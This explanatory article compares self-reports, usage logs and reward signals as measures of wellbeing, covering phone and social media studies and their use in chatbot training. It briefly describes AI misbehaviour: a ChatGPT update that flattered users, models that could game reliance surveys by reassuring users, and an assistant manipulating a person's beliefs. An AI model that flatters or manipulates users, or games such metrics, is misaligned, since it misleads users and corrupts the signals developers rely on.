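# Unreliable self-reports as a measure of user wellbeing in AI training

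## What self-reports, usage logs and reward signals measure

A self-report is a person's own answer about their behaviour, feelings or situation, given in a survey, a scale or a rating. Psychologists and statistical offices have long used self-reports. Companies that build AI chatbots now collect them too, partly to learn how their products affect people and partly to train the next version.

Suppose a chatbot company asks its users, "Do you rely on this assistant too much?", and one in five says yes. The company trains its next model to lower that share and repeats the survey, and this time one in ten says yes. People may now rely on the assistant less. But the share would also fall if the new model were better at telling people that their use was normal, or if the heaviest users no longer noticed how often they opened the app or had stopped answering surveys. It would also fall if constant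 use had come to seem ordinary, so that "too much" meant more than it did in the first survey. Training on the answers alone rewards all of these changes equally, although the company wanted only to reduce reliance.

### Kinds of self-report

The most familiar self-report of technology use is an estimate of how many minutes a day someone spends on their phone. The answer depends heavily on memory. In their meta-analysis *Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled studies that had collected both people's reports and automatic records. They explain that people struggle to recall behaviour that is frequent and woven into daily life, because the occasions are hard to remember separately. Phone use is an extreme case, since much of it consists of brief checks during other activities. People therefore estimate, and their answers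 measure what they believe they do. Someone who asks a chatbot ten short questions over a working day presumably faces the same difficulty.

A scale replaces the single estimate with a set of statements. The respondent rates each statement, and the researcher adds up the ratings. Problematic-use scales use this method to score signs of compulsive or harmful use of a technology. A recent example is the LLM-D12, a twelve-item questionnaire about dependence on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) gave it to 386 people in Spain for *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*. Six items concern tasks and decisions and six concern companionship, all rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

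Answering scale items takes less arithmetic than estimating time spent, but more self-knowledge. To rate "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions", users must compare their decisions with ones made without the chatbot, which daily users may seldom make. Another item reads "I use it sometimes without realizing how much time I spend immersed in it". Users have a basis for agreeing only if they realised this at some point, perhaps when they looked at the clock.

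Momentary ratings ask how a person feels now, or felt over the past day, so they rely very little on memory. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a set of guidelines for national statistical offices, recommends asking about feelings people experienced over a period of 24 hours or less, because longer periods introduce recall errors. Respondents still have to decide what counts as a 7 out of 10, and the question's context can sway that decision. The guidelines advise against placing wellbeing questions straight after questions about income, political beliefs or discrimination.

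A thumbs rating is a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an AI response or conversation. Giving one takes a single tap and hardly any memory, but a thumbs-up may mean that the answer was correct, that it was kind, or simply thanks and goodbye. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar signal in Meta's chatbot, a heart that users can attach to a message. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one, often as a warm close to a conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, notes that thumbs ratings there apply to a whole conversation, so they don't show which response prompted them, and that they come only from users who chose to give one.

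### What a usage log records

A usage log is an automatic record of what a person did with a device or service. A phone's log may include screen time, calls or which apps the person opened, and a chatbot's log can include the time and text of every message. The great advantage of usage logs is that they do not depend on the user's memory or self-image.

Usage logs also contain errors. Parry and colleagues list background activity that software counts as active use, gaps in coverage, technical faults, and people who behave differently because they know they are being tracked. A person who leaves a chatbot open in a browser tab all afternoon may appear to have used it for hours, while a log kept on one device misses any use on a second. These flaws matter for interpreting the modest correlation of 0.38 that Parry and colleagues found between reported and logged use. They take it as a strong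 sign that the self-reports are poor measures, but concede that disagreement alone shows only that one or both measures are inaccurate. There is good reason to trust the log for minutes of use, because a device can count them.

Usage logs become less informative as the question moves away from counting. Two students might ask a chatbot for an essay outline in the same words and leave identical logs, even though one could have written the outline unaided in ten minutes and the other could not have written it at all.

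### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when the thing measured has not changed. If a woman uses a chatbot for exactly 60 minutes every day but reports 40 minutes on Monday and 80 on Thursday, her reports are unreliable. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. If she reports 30 minutes on both days, her reports are perfectly reliable but understate her use by half.

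The errors behind such figures come in two forms, with different consequences. Random error has no pattern, so four people who each use the chatbot for 60 minutes might report 45, 75, 50 and 70, and the average is still 60. But random error also hides real relationships. If only half of the variation in people's reports comes from true differences between them, the reports have a reliability of 0.5. A true correlation of 0.40 between use and some accurately measured outcome then shrinks to 0.40 × √0.5, or about 0.28. A researcher might then miss an effect that exists, though a larger sample makes this less likely.

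Systematic error depends on something else, such as the person's mood or amount of use, so it does not average out. If twenty people all use the chatbot for 60 minutes, but the ten in low spirits report 80 and the ten in good spirits report 50, the survey will falsely show that unhappy people use it half an hour more. Asking twenty thousand people would produce the same false result with more confidence. Parry and colleagues left open which kind of error dominates in reports of media use, though they noted that more of the existing studies point to systematic error. That is the worse possibility for anyone who plans to train on the answers, since a chatbot can alter a person's mood as well as their use.

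The chatbot scale's high reliability could easily be mistaken for validity. Tran and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89. Alpha is a common index of reliability that rises when people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others. By the standard formula, twelve items need an average correlation of only about 0.4 to reach that figure. To check whether the items capture dependence, the researchers compared the scores with other questionnaires and found that people with higher scores also reported more internet addiction and more trust in their chatbot. Those who said they used it several times a day averaged 18 points on the task-and-decision items (range 6 to 36), against 13.5 for those who used it less than daily. These results are consistent with real dependence, but also with people thinking of themselves as heavy users and answering every question in that light.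 The two explanations are hard to tell apart without logs or some observation of behaviour.

### How a rating becomes a reward signal

A reward signal is the number that training pushes a model to increase. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a ChatGPT update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, describes how this training works. The model writes responses to a prompt, and developers rate each response using one or more reward signals. They then adjust the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and repeat the process many times.

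Developers can use ratings directly as a reward signal by scoring a response 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, then training the model towards the responses that scored 1. But during training the model writes many new responses that no user has seen, so developers usually train a second model to predict how users would rate them.

The second model is called a preference model when it predicts which responses people prefer. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose one. The preference model gives each response a score, and in the standard (Bradley–Terry) form, the predicted chance that people prefer response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances match people's choices. The model can then score any new response without a human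 present. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that such comparisons normally come from a single session. They are cheap to collect and record what pleased someone at the time, but they don't show how the advice turned out.

Han and colleagues built a similar predictor from single reactions. They took a million examples from Meta's chatbot, each with up to ten turns of conversation, and labelled each response 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if not. They raised the share of hearts in the data to 10% to give the predictor enough of them to learn from. The predictor, called P[Love], estimates the probability that a response will get a heart. To train the chatbot, they had it write four candidate responses at a time and updated it towards the selected one, with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

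*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes a simple regression that used 23 features of the dialogue and the candidate reply to predict the scores Amazon Alexa users gave to conversations. Its developers had 4,340 scored dialogues and left out the unscored ones, and they acknowledged that this introduced a significant bias. Han and colleagues counted silence as the absence of a heart. Neither method shows what the silent users thought, and at Meta users were silent after about 999 of every 1,000 messages.

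The same rating can also be used only for evaluation, to inform a decision about a model rather than to train it. Han and colleagues used P[Love] this way too. They scored ten versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and compared the scores with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. The correlation was an impressive 0.95, but they had not trained those versions directly to win hearts. P[Love] predicts only hearts, and it may predict them much less well for a model trained to raise the P[Love] score.

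In practice, developers can end up using the same measure for both training and evaluation. OpenAI added thumbs ratings to the reward signals for its April 2025 update and also looked at thumbs ratings when it tested the update on a small share of users, so the test could not independently check that part of the training. A company can also let a survey shape its product without training on it, if it builds ten candidate models and releases the one that gets the best answers. A strictly held-out measure is one that developers use neither to train a model nor to select it. Anderson and colleagues propose asking willing users about their regrets, progress and wellbeing days or weeks after a conversation. They would use the answers only for evaluation at first, and then for training where researchers have validated them.

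### Reliance, wellbeing and agency

The company's survey question was about reliance, but the concern behind it probably also includes whether people fare well and whether they still run their own lives. Self-reports measure some of these three things better than others.

Reliance is how far a person depends on an AI system for tasks, decisions or emotional support, whether or not they notice it. Some of it can be observed without asking them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests tracking whether people click through to sources and ask follow-up questions, since someone who relies on a system's answers but rarely verifies them may be relying on it too much. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs in the text of conversations, such as compulsive returning, distress about message limits and dismissal of other sources of help. But they could examine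 conversations only one at a time, so they would miss a habit that becomes apparent only across hundreds of short chats. It is also hard to tell from logs how a person would manage without the assistant.

Subjective wellbeing is how a person feels and how they judge their life. The OECD divides it into life evaluation, feelings, and a sense of living well that includes meaning and autonomy. Self-reports are much stronger evidence here, and logs of app use could not replace them, because the person's own view is a large part of what researchers want to measure. The OECD does not accept answers given on someone's behalf by another member of the household. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, calls self-report a natural method for the subject but insists that researchers still test its reliability and validity. Some of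 those tests have supported it. According to *Theory and validity of life satisfaction scales*, answers stay stable while people's conditions do, shift when their circumstances change, and correlate with measures that do not rely on self-report. The answers still contain some error. For instance, people give higher ratings on average by telephone than face to face.

Anderson and colleagues use "well-being" more broadly, to include how well a person functions over the longer run. A pleasant mood after a conversation is weak evidence of well-being in this sense, because feelings in the moment can be misleading. An athlete, for example, may be in pain during the training session she is later proudest of.

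Agency is a person's capacity to form their own judgements and act on their own values, and it is the hardest of the three to measure by asking people about it. Sharma and colleagues study a closely related concept, situational disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs become inaccurate, their value judgements stop being their own, or their actions stop matching their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might persuade this person that the forest is scrubland, pressure them without their noticing into ranking jobs above conservation, or draft a public comment that misstates their view. In the first two cases, the person could sincerely report that they had made up their own mind. A transcript may not show whether they had, because it seldom reveals what the person valued beforehand.

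The three targets do not always change together. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a traveller who has lost the skill of navigating by the stars and now relies on GPS, but is just as able to go where they want. Someone else might consult a chatbot once a month, feel better each time, and come away with a false belief about their marriage. The sense of autonomy in the OECD's definition is also a feeling, and a person can have it while their judgement is getting worse. Evidence about one target therefore may not apply to the others. For example, people's estimates of their phone time match the logs poorly, but this is no reason to disbelieve them when they say they are unhappy. Nor does the good record of life-satisfaction scales justify trusting the same people's answers about how much they depend on a chatbot.

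## Phone and social media use: people's estimates against their logs

For years, researchers have studied the effects of phones and social media by asking people questions such as "How many times did you open Facebook yesterday?" Douglas Parry, an information scientist at Stellenbosch University, gives this example in *Do self-reports accurately capture media use?*, which describes how the meta-analysis in the previous section came about. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, he and five colleagues set out to find every study that had both asked people about their use and logged it.

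### The pooled studies

Parry and colleagues preregistered their analysis, publishing their methods and expectations before they collected the data. They expected a small-to-medium positive correlation between people's estimates and their logs. They searched five research databases and a collection of dissertations, went through five journals by hand, and asked on Twitter and Facebook for unpublished data. They accepted only studies published since 2007, the year of the first iPhone, and left out studies of clinical groups. They found 12,132 records, kept 224 after reading titles and abstracts, and kept 32 after reading those in full. Another 15 came from reference lists and later citations, for a total of 47.

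Many of the 47 studies made more than one comparison, so together they supplied 106 correlations. Parry and colleagues split these between two analyses and ran a third analysis on the averages.

One analysis of reported use, such as minutes per day or number of calls, pooled 66 correlations from 44 studies. The result was the 0.38 mentioned earlier, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.42. There is no agreed threshold for how closely two measures of the same behaviour should match. Parry and colleagues treated correlations above 0.7 as strong evidence of a match, 0.5 to 0.7 as acceptable, and anything lower as inadequate. Only 17 of the 66 reached 0.5.

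In a separate analysis of 40 correlations from 19 studies, problematic-use scales had a pooled correlation of only 0.25 with logged use (interval 0.20 to 0.29).

A correlation shows whether people who report more use also have more logged use, but it doesn't detect errors that everyone shares. If everybody reported double their real use, the correlation would be a perfect 1. To measure accuracy, Parry and colleagues compared the average report with the average log in 49 cases. The two averages were within 5% of each other in only three cases. Of the rest, people reported too much in 23 and too little in the other 23. Across all the studies, the reports were 21% too high, but the confidence interval ran from 6% too low to 54% too high, so the direction of the error is uncertain. People tended to overstate durations and understate counts, although the difference between the two narrowly missed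 statistical significance.

People's estimates can correlate strongly with their logs and still be very inaccurate. The highest correlation in the collection, 0.87, came from a group of 45 people who reported an average of 73 minutes of social media use, compared with 4 minutes in their log.

### What a correlation of 0.38 is worth

A correlation of 0.38 means that reports and logs share only about 14% of their variance (0.38 squared). Suppose that people's real daily phone use has a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 120 minutes. Someone who guessed the average for everybody would typically be wrong by about 120 minutes, and the best straight-line prediction from each person's own report would still be wrong by about 111. If both measures follow roughly bell-shaped distributions and two people are picked at random, the one who reports more use really does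 use the phone more about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Such noise makes real effects hard to find. If phone use and hours of sleep have a true correlation of −0.30, researchers who measure sleep accurately but rely on people's reports of phone use should expect to see a correlation of about −0.11. That is −0.30 multiplied by 0.38, the correlation between reports and logs, assuming that the logs are accurate and the errors in the reports are purely random. Phone use would seem to account for about 1% of the variation in sleep instead of 9%. A study needs around 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting the true correlation, but around 600 for the weaker one. Many researchers with smaller samples would wrongly conclude that phone use is unrelated to sleep.

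This calculation holds only for random error. Systematic error can exaggerate a relationship instead of shrinking it.

The correlations also varied widely around the average of 0.38. I-squared, the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than chance, was about 92%. It was this high partly because several studies had thousands of participants, which leaves little room for chance. The size of the differences matters more than I-squared. Based on the spread Parry and colleagues estimated, the true correlation would lie between roughly 0.18 and 0.55 in 95% of settings. Some questions probably work tolerably well in some populations, but even near the top of that range the match between estimates and logs is only just acceptable.

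Parry and colleagues tested whether the correlation between people's estimates and their logs depends on what is measured and how. They compared phones with social media, durations with counts, single questions with scales, and different populations and kinds of log, and found no reliable difference. They warn that these comparisons had little statistical power, and they had only one correlation each for games and computers. Correlations can vary widely even within a single study. Kobayashi and Boase (2012), in *No Such Effect?*, compared survey answers with logs from 310 Android users in Japan, and the four correlations Parry and colleagues took from that study range from 0.04 to 0.48.

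### Calls, web use, smartphones and Facebook

People misreport even their calls and texts, which should be among the easier things to report because each has a clear beginning and end. In *Measuring Mobile Phone Use*, Boase and Ling (2013) compared self-reports from a nationally representative survey of adults in Norway with server logs. The meta-analysis includes two correlations from this study, 0.58 and 0.55, each based on 426 people. Both are well above the average, but the same people overstated their activity by about 60%. They answered more accurately when they chose a category for how often they used their phones than when they gave a number for "yesterday". Boase and Ling still judged the validity of the answers to be low, and estimated that about 40% of the mobile phone studies in communication journals relied on answers of this kind.

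The main study of self-reported internet use is Michael Scharkow's from 2016, which used a large German household panel whose members had tracking software on their computers. Jürgens, Stark and Magin (2019), in *Two Half-Truths Make a Whole?*, report that its correlations between self-reported and logged use ranged from 0.15 to 0.57 across time online, social networks, video platforms and auction sites, and that people generally tended to overestimate their use. The meta-analysis gives a correlation of 0.40 for Scharkow's study, based on 3,401 people.

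In *Do smartphone usage scales predict behavior?*, Ellis, Davidson and colleagues (2019) used Screen Time, the log Apple builds into its phones. They recruited 238 iPhone owners, most through a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants estimated their daily phone time, pickups and notifications, and completed ten published scales. They then copied out their Screen Time figures, which provided six complete days of data for each person.

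The participants' average estimate of their time was close to the logged average, at 227 minutes a day against 233. Individual estimates were much less accurate, with a correlation of 0.48 between estimated and logged time. The averages were close because overestimates and underestimates offset each other. Participants guessed that they received an average of 39 notifications a day, less than half the logged 90, but the correlation was slightly higher than for time, at 0.53. They also underestimated pickups, guessing 46 a day against a logged 86, and the correlation was weaker than for time.

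*How Well Do People Report Time Spent on Facebook?* (Ernala, Burke and colleagues, 2020) reports by far the largest comparison. Two of its four authors worked at Facebook and could match survey answers to the company's server logs, which few outside researchers can do. An invitation at the top of people's news feeds in 15 countries drew 49,934 participants. Each answered one of ten questions, most of them taken from earlier research and national surveys, so about 5,000 people answered each question. Correlations between the answers and the logs ranged from 0.23 to 0.42.

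Three of the questions asked for daily time as an open number and differed mainly in the unit:

| Unit of the answer | Share who over-reported | Average size of error | Correlation with log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 89% | 189 minutes | 0.29 |
| Minutes | 52% | 88 minutes | 0.25 |
| Hours and minutes | 86% | 256 minutes | 0.24 |

People who answered in hours reported an average of four hours a day, when the logs showed 1.3. Ernala and colleagues suspect that the word "hours" makes people assume they must spend more than one. The researchers balanced the questions across respondents, so the groups should have had similar habits. If a company switched its survey from hours to minutes, reported use would probably drop sharply even if actual use stayed the same. However, the unit made little difference to how well the answers ranked people by use.

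Multiple-choice questions did better. The best two, one about time and one about visits, had correlations of 0.40 and 0.42 with the logs. But 73% of people chose the wrong bracket for their time. A fifth placed themselves in the top bracket, above three hours a day, where only 6% belonged. People tended to underestimate their visits instead, with 49% choosing too low a bracket and 18% choosing one too high.

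On average, the respondents rated their answers between "somewhat accurate" and "very accurate", but these ratings barely correlated with their errors (−0.07). A survey designer therefore can't identify the accurate answers by asking people how sure they are.

These figures may somewhat overstate ordinary users' errors. Survey respondents spent more than twice as much time on Facebook as a random sample of users, and heavier users made larger errors on most of the questions.

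### Why frequent habits are hard to report

To estimate their average minutes of use per day, people have to decide what counts as use, recall the occasions, judge how long each one lasted, add up the times, and divide by the number of days. Almost every step is difficult for phone and social media use.

People interpret the question differently. Ernala and colleagues point out that some may include time spent reading Facebook notifications, while others count only active scrolling and typing. Averages are ambiguous too. Someone who uses Facebook for 30 minutes on three days of the week might leave out the other days and answer "30 minutes", while researchers averaging over all seven days would get about 13 minutes.

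Recall is the harder problem, since nobody remembers every brief check. Participants in Ellis and colleagues' study picked up their phones about 600 times a week. Parry and colleagues also point out that when someone uses Facebook while listening to music or checking email, it is unclear even at the time which activity the minutes belong to.

When people rely on a general impression of their habits, their estimates of how often they use their phones should suffer most, and some evidence suggests they do. In *Beyond self-report*, Andrews, Ellis and colleagues (2015) logged the phones of 23 people for two weeks. They judged the estimates of time to be adequate for many purposes, but found no correlation between the estimated and actual number of uses. With so few people, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Ellis and colleagues' figures for pickups, from a sample ten times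 as large, also suggest that people estimate counts poorly.

Forgetting explains why people undercount their visits better than it explains why they overstate their time. People may overstate time spent on activities that are prominent in their minds. Ernala and colleagues mention an informal focus group in which students said they thought about Facebook "all the time", which may have raised their estimates. Prominence could also explain why Ellis and colleagues' participants were right on average about their phone use as a whole, while the 1,585 people in *Associations between self-reports and device-reports of social networking site use* (2021) overestimated their social network use compared with the same Apple log. Perhaps people notice social media more than maps or messages. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly.

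A general impression can also pull answers towards whatever seems normal. Vanden Abeele, Beullens and Roe (2013) compared the reports of 466 Flemish phone users with data from their network providers. Light users tended to overestimate their use and heavy users to underestimate it. This systematic error makes people look more alike than they are. It can also hide change. Suppose someone uses a service for 30 minutes a day and reports 60, then after a redesign uses it for four hours and reports three. Real use has risen by 210 minutes, but reported use has risen by only 120. Heavy users don't always underestimate, as the Facebook results show. But several studies have found that accuracy depends on how much a person uses the technology, and others have linked accuracy to wellbeing.

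### Errors in the logs

All of these comparisons treat the log as the standard, but some of the logs were poor. Ernala and colleagues describe a study by Junco in which 45 American students reported using Facebook for 145 minutes a day, while monitoring software recorded 26. The software ran only on their laptops, so it missed any time they spent on Facebook on their phones. Students who used Facebook on their phones would have appeared to exaggerate even if their estimates were accurate.

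Logs that miss some of a person's devices can be a serious problem even in careful studies. Jürgens and colleagues asked a sample of German internet users to install tracking software on their computers, phones and tablets. Of the 354 people they kept for analysis, 243 supplied data only from a computer, 25 only from a mobile device, 13 from both, and 73 from neither. They also describe technical faults that depend on the device. One method of tracking Android phones stops when the battery runs low, and on iPhones their software had to estimate how long people spent on a page from the timing of network requests. People who agree to let researchers track their phones may also differ from people who refuse.

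Facebook's own logs avoid most of these gaps, but they also depend on how use is defined. Facebook stopped counting time when a person went more than 30 seconds without clicking, scrolling, typing or navigating. If someone watched a three-minute video without touching the screen, most of that time would apparently not be counted. This might explain some of the over-reporting, but it could hardly explain a difference between 1.3 hours and four.

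Errors in the logs could explain the self-reports' low correlation with them only if the logs were very unreliable. If two measures of the same behaviour contain only random and unrelated errors, the correlation between them equals the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A correlation of 0.38 means that this product is about 0.14. If the logs have a reliability of 0.9, the self-reports have a reliability of only 0.16. For the self-reports to reach a respectable 0.7, the logs would need a reliability of about 0.2, which means that four fifths of their variation would be noise. That may be true of a few badly incomplete logs, but it isn't credible for Screen Time or Facebook's servers. Even against those logs, people's estimates had correlations of no more than 0.53 in the studies by Ellis and colleagues and Ernala and colleagues.

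Researchers have nevertheless become more sceptical of logs. Kobayashi and Boase described theirs as "error-free" in 2012. A later study, *Measuring Facebook use*, calls that assumption unrealistic and uses a statistical model that allows for errors in both the survey and the log. Cernat et al. (2024), in *Estimating measurement quality in digital trace data and surveys*, likewise estimate the quality of both sources together, without treating either as the truth. Some of the disagreement behind the 0.38 therefore comes from errors in the logs, but this work gives no reason to go back to trusting people's estimates of their minutes.

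The choice of log also matters. In Ellis and colleagues' data, logged minutes and logged pickups had a correlation of only 0.39, about the same as the average correlation between reports and logs. A heavy user might watch films on a phone in the evening or check it every ten minutes, so a survey answer could match one log well and the other poorly. Parry and colleagues guarded against this by comparing estimates only with the equivalent log, minutes with minutes and pickups with pickups. *Measuring the accuracy of self-reported Instagram behavior* (Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues, 2025) checked people's reports of detailed Instagram behaviour against donated data, because total time does not distinguish active use from passive use.

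### Problematic-use scales and time

The correlation for problematic-use scales, 0.25, is lower than the 0.38 but should be read differently, because these scales measure distress, loss of control and conflict with other parts of life. A nurse who spends five hours a day on video calls with family abroad may have no problem, while a student who spends one hour may be failing a course because of it. Even a perfect measure of harm would therefore not correlate perfectly with minutes of use. Parry and colleagues accept this, but they object to researchers using the scales as a stand-in for amount of use and then drawing conclusions about the effects of screen time.

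Ellis and colleagues' results support that objection. The best of their ten scales, the 33-item Smartphone Addiction Scale, correlated with logged time at 0.40, while the single question about minutes per day correlated at 0.48. The scales correlated much more strongly with one another than with logged time. Scores on the Smartphone Addiction Scale and the Mobile Phone Problem Use Scale correlated at 0.82, which suggests that both capture something stable about how people see their phone use. A log of minutes cannot show whether that is harm, worry or a general readiness to agree with negative statements.

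*Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (Yang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) examines the same problem on TikTok with more detailed logs. Yang, Mousavi and colleagues asked 1,590 TikTok users six questions adapted from a Facebook addiction scale, and also asked them directly whether they considered themselves addicted. They classed 27% as highly likely to be addicted. They stress that addiction is defined by harm rather than amount of use, just as doctors do not diagnose alcoholism by counting drinks.

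European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their data, and the researchers invited everyone in the survey to request theirs from TikTok and donate it. They received usable logs from 107 people, covering more than four million video views. The logs recorded when each video started but not how long the person watched, so the researchers estimated viewing time from the gap before the next video and treated gaps of more than about three minutes as breaks.

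The group highly likely to be addicted watched for an average of 87 minutes a day, compared with 50 in the group least likely to be addicted. They also came back sooner, after four or five hours instead of nine. But both groups' sessions were about the same length, and they finished and liked similar shares of videos. These results fit the earlier ones well. Scores on the scale are somewhat related to behaviour, more clearly to how often people return than to how long each session lasts.

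Yang and colleagues then tried to predict the survey answers from the logs. They trained several standard classifiers on viewing time, session size, the gaps between sessions and the share of videos with a positive tone. The best one correctly identified 46% of the people rated highly likely to be addicted when it only had to separate them from everyone else, and 64% when it sorted people into three groups. These percentages are rough because the study had only 107 volunteers, and TikTok itself could draw on far richer data. Still, a company that relied on such basic measures of use could overlook many of the people who say they can't stop.

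## Reporting errors that vary with mood and wellbeing

Suppose that phone use and distress are unrelated, but researchers have only people's own estimates of their use. Real daily use has a standard deviation of two hours, and random error in the estimates has the same standard deviation. Random error alone would leave the correlation between estimated use and distress at zero. But suppose distressed people also feel that they are always on their phones, and each standard deviation of extra distress adds half an hour to the estimate. The correlation becomes about 0.17, which a survey of three hundred people would probably find statistically significant.

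Error of this kind can distort a real link just as badly. Random error alone would shrink a true correlation of 0.10 to 0.07, but if distress also added half an hour to people's estimates, the measured correlation would be 0.24. If distress took half an hour off, the measured correlation would be −0.11, and distressed people would appear to be the lighter users. Researchers can correct for random error by dividing a correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability, but when mood-related error has already made the correlation too high, this correction raises it further. To detect the problem, they need a second measure that does not depend on mood.

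### Depression and overestimates

Sewall, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *How psychosocial well-being and usage amount predict inaccuracies in retrospective estimates*, compared 325 iPhone users' estimates of their weekly use with their Apple Screen Time figures. The participants also answered questions about depression, loneliness and life satisfaction. Their estimates were off by an average of 19.1 hours a week for total phone use and 12.2 hours for social media. Estimated use consistently correlated more strongly with the wellbeing measures than logged use did, and the size of people's errors varied with their wellbeing.

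Larger errors among depressed people would inflate the correlation between estimated phone use and depression if they were mostly overestimates. If some people guessed far too high and others far too low, the errors would mostly add noise. *The role of depression in the discrepancy between estimated and actual smartphone use* (2021) examines the direction of these errors, also with 325 iPhone users, by fitting a curved surface to estimated use, logged use and depression together. Depression was more strongly associated with overestimating than with underestimating. It was also more strongly associated with inaccuracy among lighter users, perhaps because they have more room to overestimate.

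Writing for Flux, a researcher who worked on Parry and colleagues' meta-analysis compares studying phone use through self-reports to studying Covid-19 through people's guesses about whether they had it, if those who had it were the most likely to guess wrong. The researcher had been a therapist at a college counselling centre and had accepted the usual view that phones were harming students. But when the researcher used logs to follow young adults over time, increases in phone use did not go with increases in depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts.

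Sewall and colleagues suggest that estimates capture perceived use, which may have its own causes and consequences. Okoshi, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Cyberoception*, propose using such perceptions to help computers recognise emotion. In their ten-day study, people's sense of how often they turned on their phones was related to how positive or negative their emotions were. They analysed data from only 22 people, so the result is suggestive at best.

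### The same people, measured three ways

In *Quantifying Smartphone “Use”*, Shaw, Ellis and colleagues (2020) collected estimates of phone use, usage logs and scores on a problematic-use scale from the same participants. In their first study, 46 staff and students at the University of Lincoln installed an app that recorded when their phone's screen turned on or off. Scores on the Smartphone Addiction Scale correlated with anxiety, depression and stress at 0.39 to 0.53. No correlation between these measures and logged time or pickups was above 0.11.

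The second study had 199 iPhone owners, who copied out their Screen Time figures. Its correlations with mental health were as follows:

| Measure of phone use | Anxiety | Depression | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone Addiction Scale | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Estimated daily time | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Logged daily time | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Estimated pickups | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Logged pickups | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

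Estimated time had slightly higher correlations than logged time, as Sewall and colleagues would predict, but the differences were not statistically significant, so they only weakly support the idea that mood inflates estimates of time. The addiction scale's correlations exceeded all the others by much more. Shaw and colleagues also compared 50 people who scored above the usual cutoffs for both anxiety and depression with 124 who scored below both. The first group used their phones for 4.7 hours a day and the second for 4.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but their average addiction scores were 116 and 99. A researcher who treated the scale as a measure of use would wrongly conclude that anxious and depressed people use their phones much more.

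Noise in the logs probably doesn't explain this, because people's logged time was about as consistent from day to day as their answers were from item to item. The scale may detect harm that minutes of use do not reflect, or distressed people may judge their phone habits harshly, as they judge much else about themselves. Shaw and colleagues conclude that addressing people's worries about their phones would help more than reducing phone use. That goes beyond the evidence, since a single survey cannot show whether the worry causes the distress or the reverse.

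People's opinions of a technology can affect their answers too. *Mindsets Matter*, a study of 29,284 people in 15 countries, combined survey answers with Facebook's server logs. Among people who thought Facebook was bad for them and for society, those who spent more time on it reported lower wellbeing. There was no significant link among people who thought it was good. These beliefs made more difference when time was self-reported than when it came from the logs, so some of their influence probably came from changing how people estimated their time.

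Other comparisons are mixed. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* covers 495 American adolescents and found that reported and tracked social media use had almost the same association with externalising symptoms such as aggression (0.06 and 0.07). Only reported use over the past year was associated with internalising symptoms such as anxiety and low mood, and that association was very small (0.05). Logged use is also sometimes related to wellbeing. Gladkaya and Krasnova (2024), in *Objective Social Media Use and Well-Being*, found no association for total time on social networks, but people who spent more time on TikTok had lower life satisfaction and more anxiety and depression.

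### When questions about use change answers about mood

Questions about use can also introduce error into answers about mood. Mieczkowski, Lee and Hancock (2020), in *Priming Effects of Social Media Use Scales on Well-Being Outcomes*, varied which scale people completed before reporting their mental health. Those who started with a social media addiction scale reported more depression than those who started with a scale about the intensity of their use.

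Zhao (2022), in *Exploring the impact of priming on young adults' mental health*, followed this up with 581 students in ten groups. Half the groups answered questions about depression and half about self-esteem. Within each half, one group began with a six-item social media addiction scale, one began with a social media intensity scale, two answered the mental health questions first, and one saw no social media questions. The addiction scale included the statement that "you use social media so much that it has had a negative impact" on work or studies.

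Students who answered the addiction scale first had an average depression score of 20.5, compared with 16.6 for those who answered only the depression questions. Zhao scored each of the nine depression questions from 1 to 4, but clinicians score them from 0 to 3 and treat a total of 10 or more as a sign of possible depression. The averages are about 11.5 and 7.6 on the clinical scoring, so answering six questions about social media first was enough to move the average from below the cutoff to above it. Self-esteem scores hardly varied with question order.

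Zhao's results differ from the earlier ones in that the students who began with the intensity scale averaged 19.5, not significantly less than those who began with the addiction scale. The negative wording may therefore not be the whole explanation. Zhao also removed 186 people who failed attention checks or could not correctly answer questions about the survey, such as which part came first, so the remaining students may have been unusually aware of the order.

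If the earlier questions raised everyone's depression score by four points, the correlation between use and depression would stay the same. It would rise only if the questions affected some people more than others, for instance because heavy users had more bad experiences to recall. Such a difference might partly explain the high correlations in Shaw and colleagues' second study, where they list the addiction scale just before the mental health scales. But in their first study they list it after them, and the correlations were at least as high for two of the three measures. If people answered in the order listed, carry-over from one scale to the next can't be the main explanation.

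In another of Zhao's experiments, students who read an article about the benefits of social media reported less depression and higher self-esteem than those who read about its harms. The article may have briefly changed their mood, or only how they judged it.

### Video games and publishers' play records

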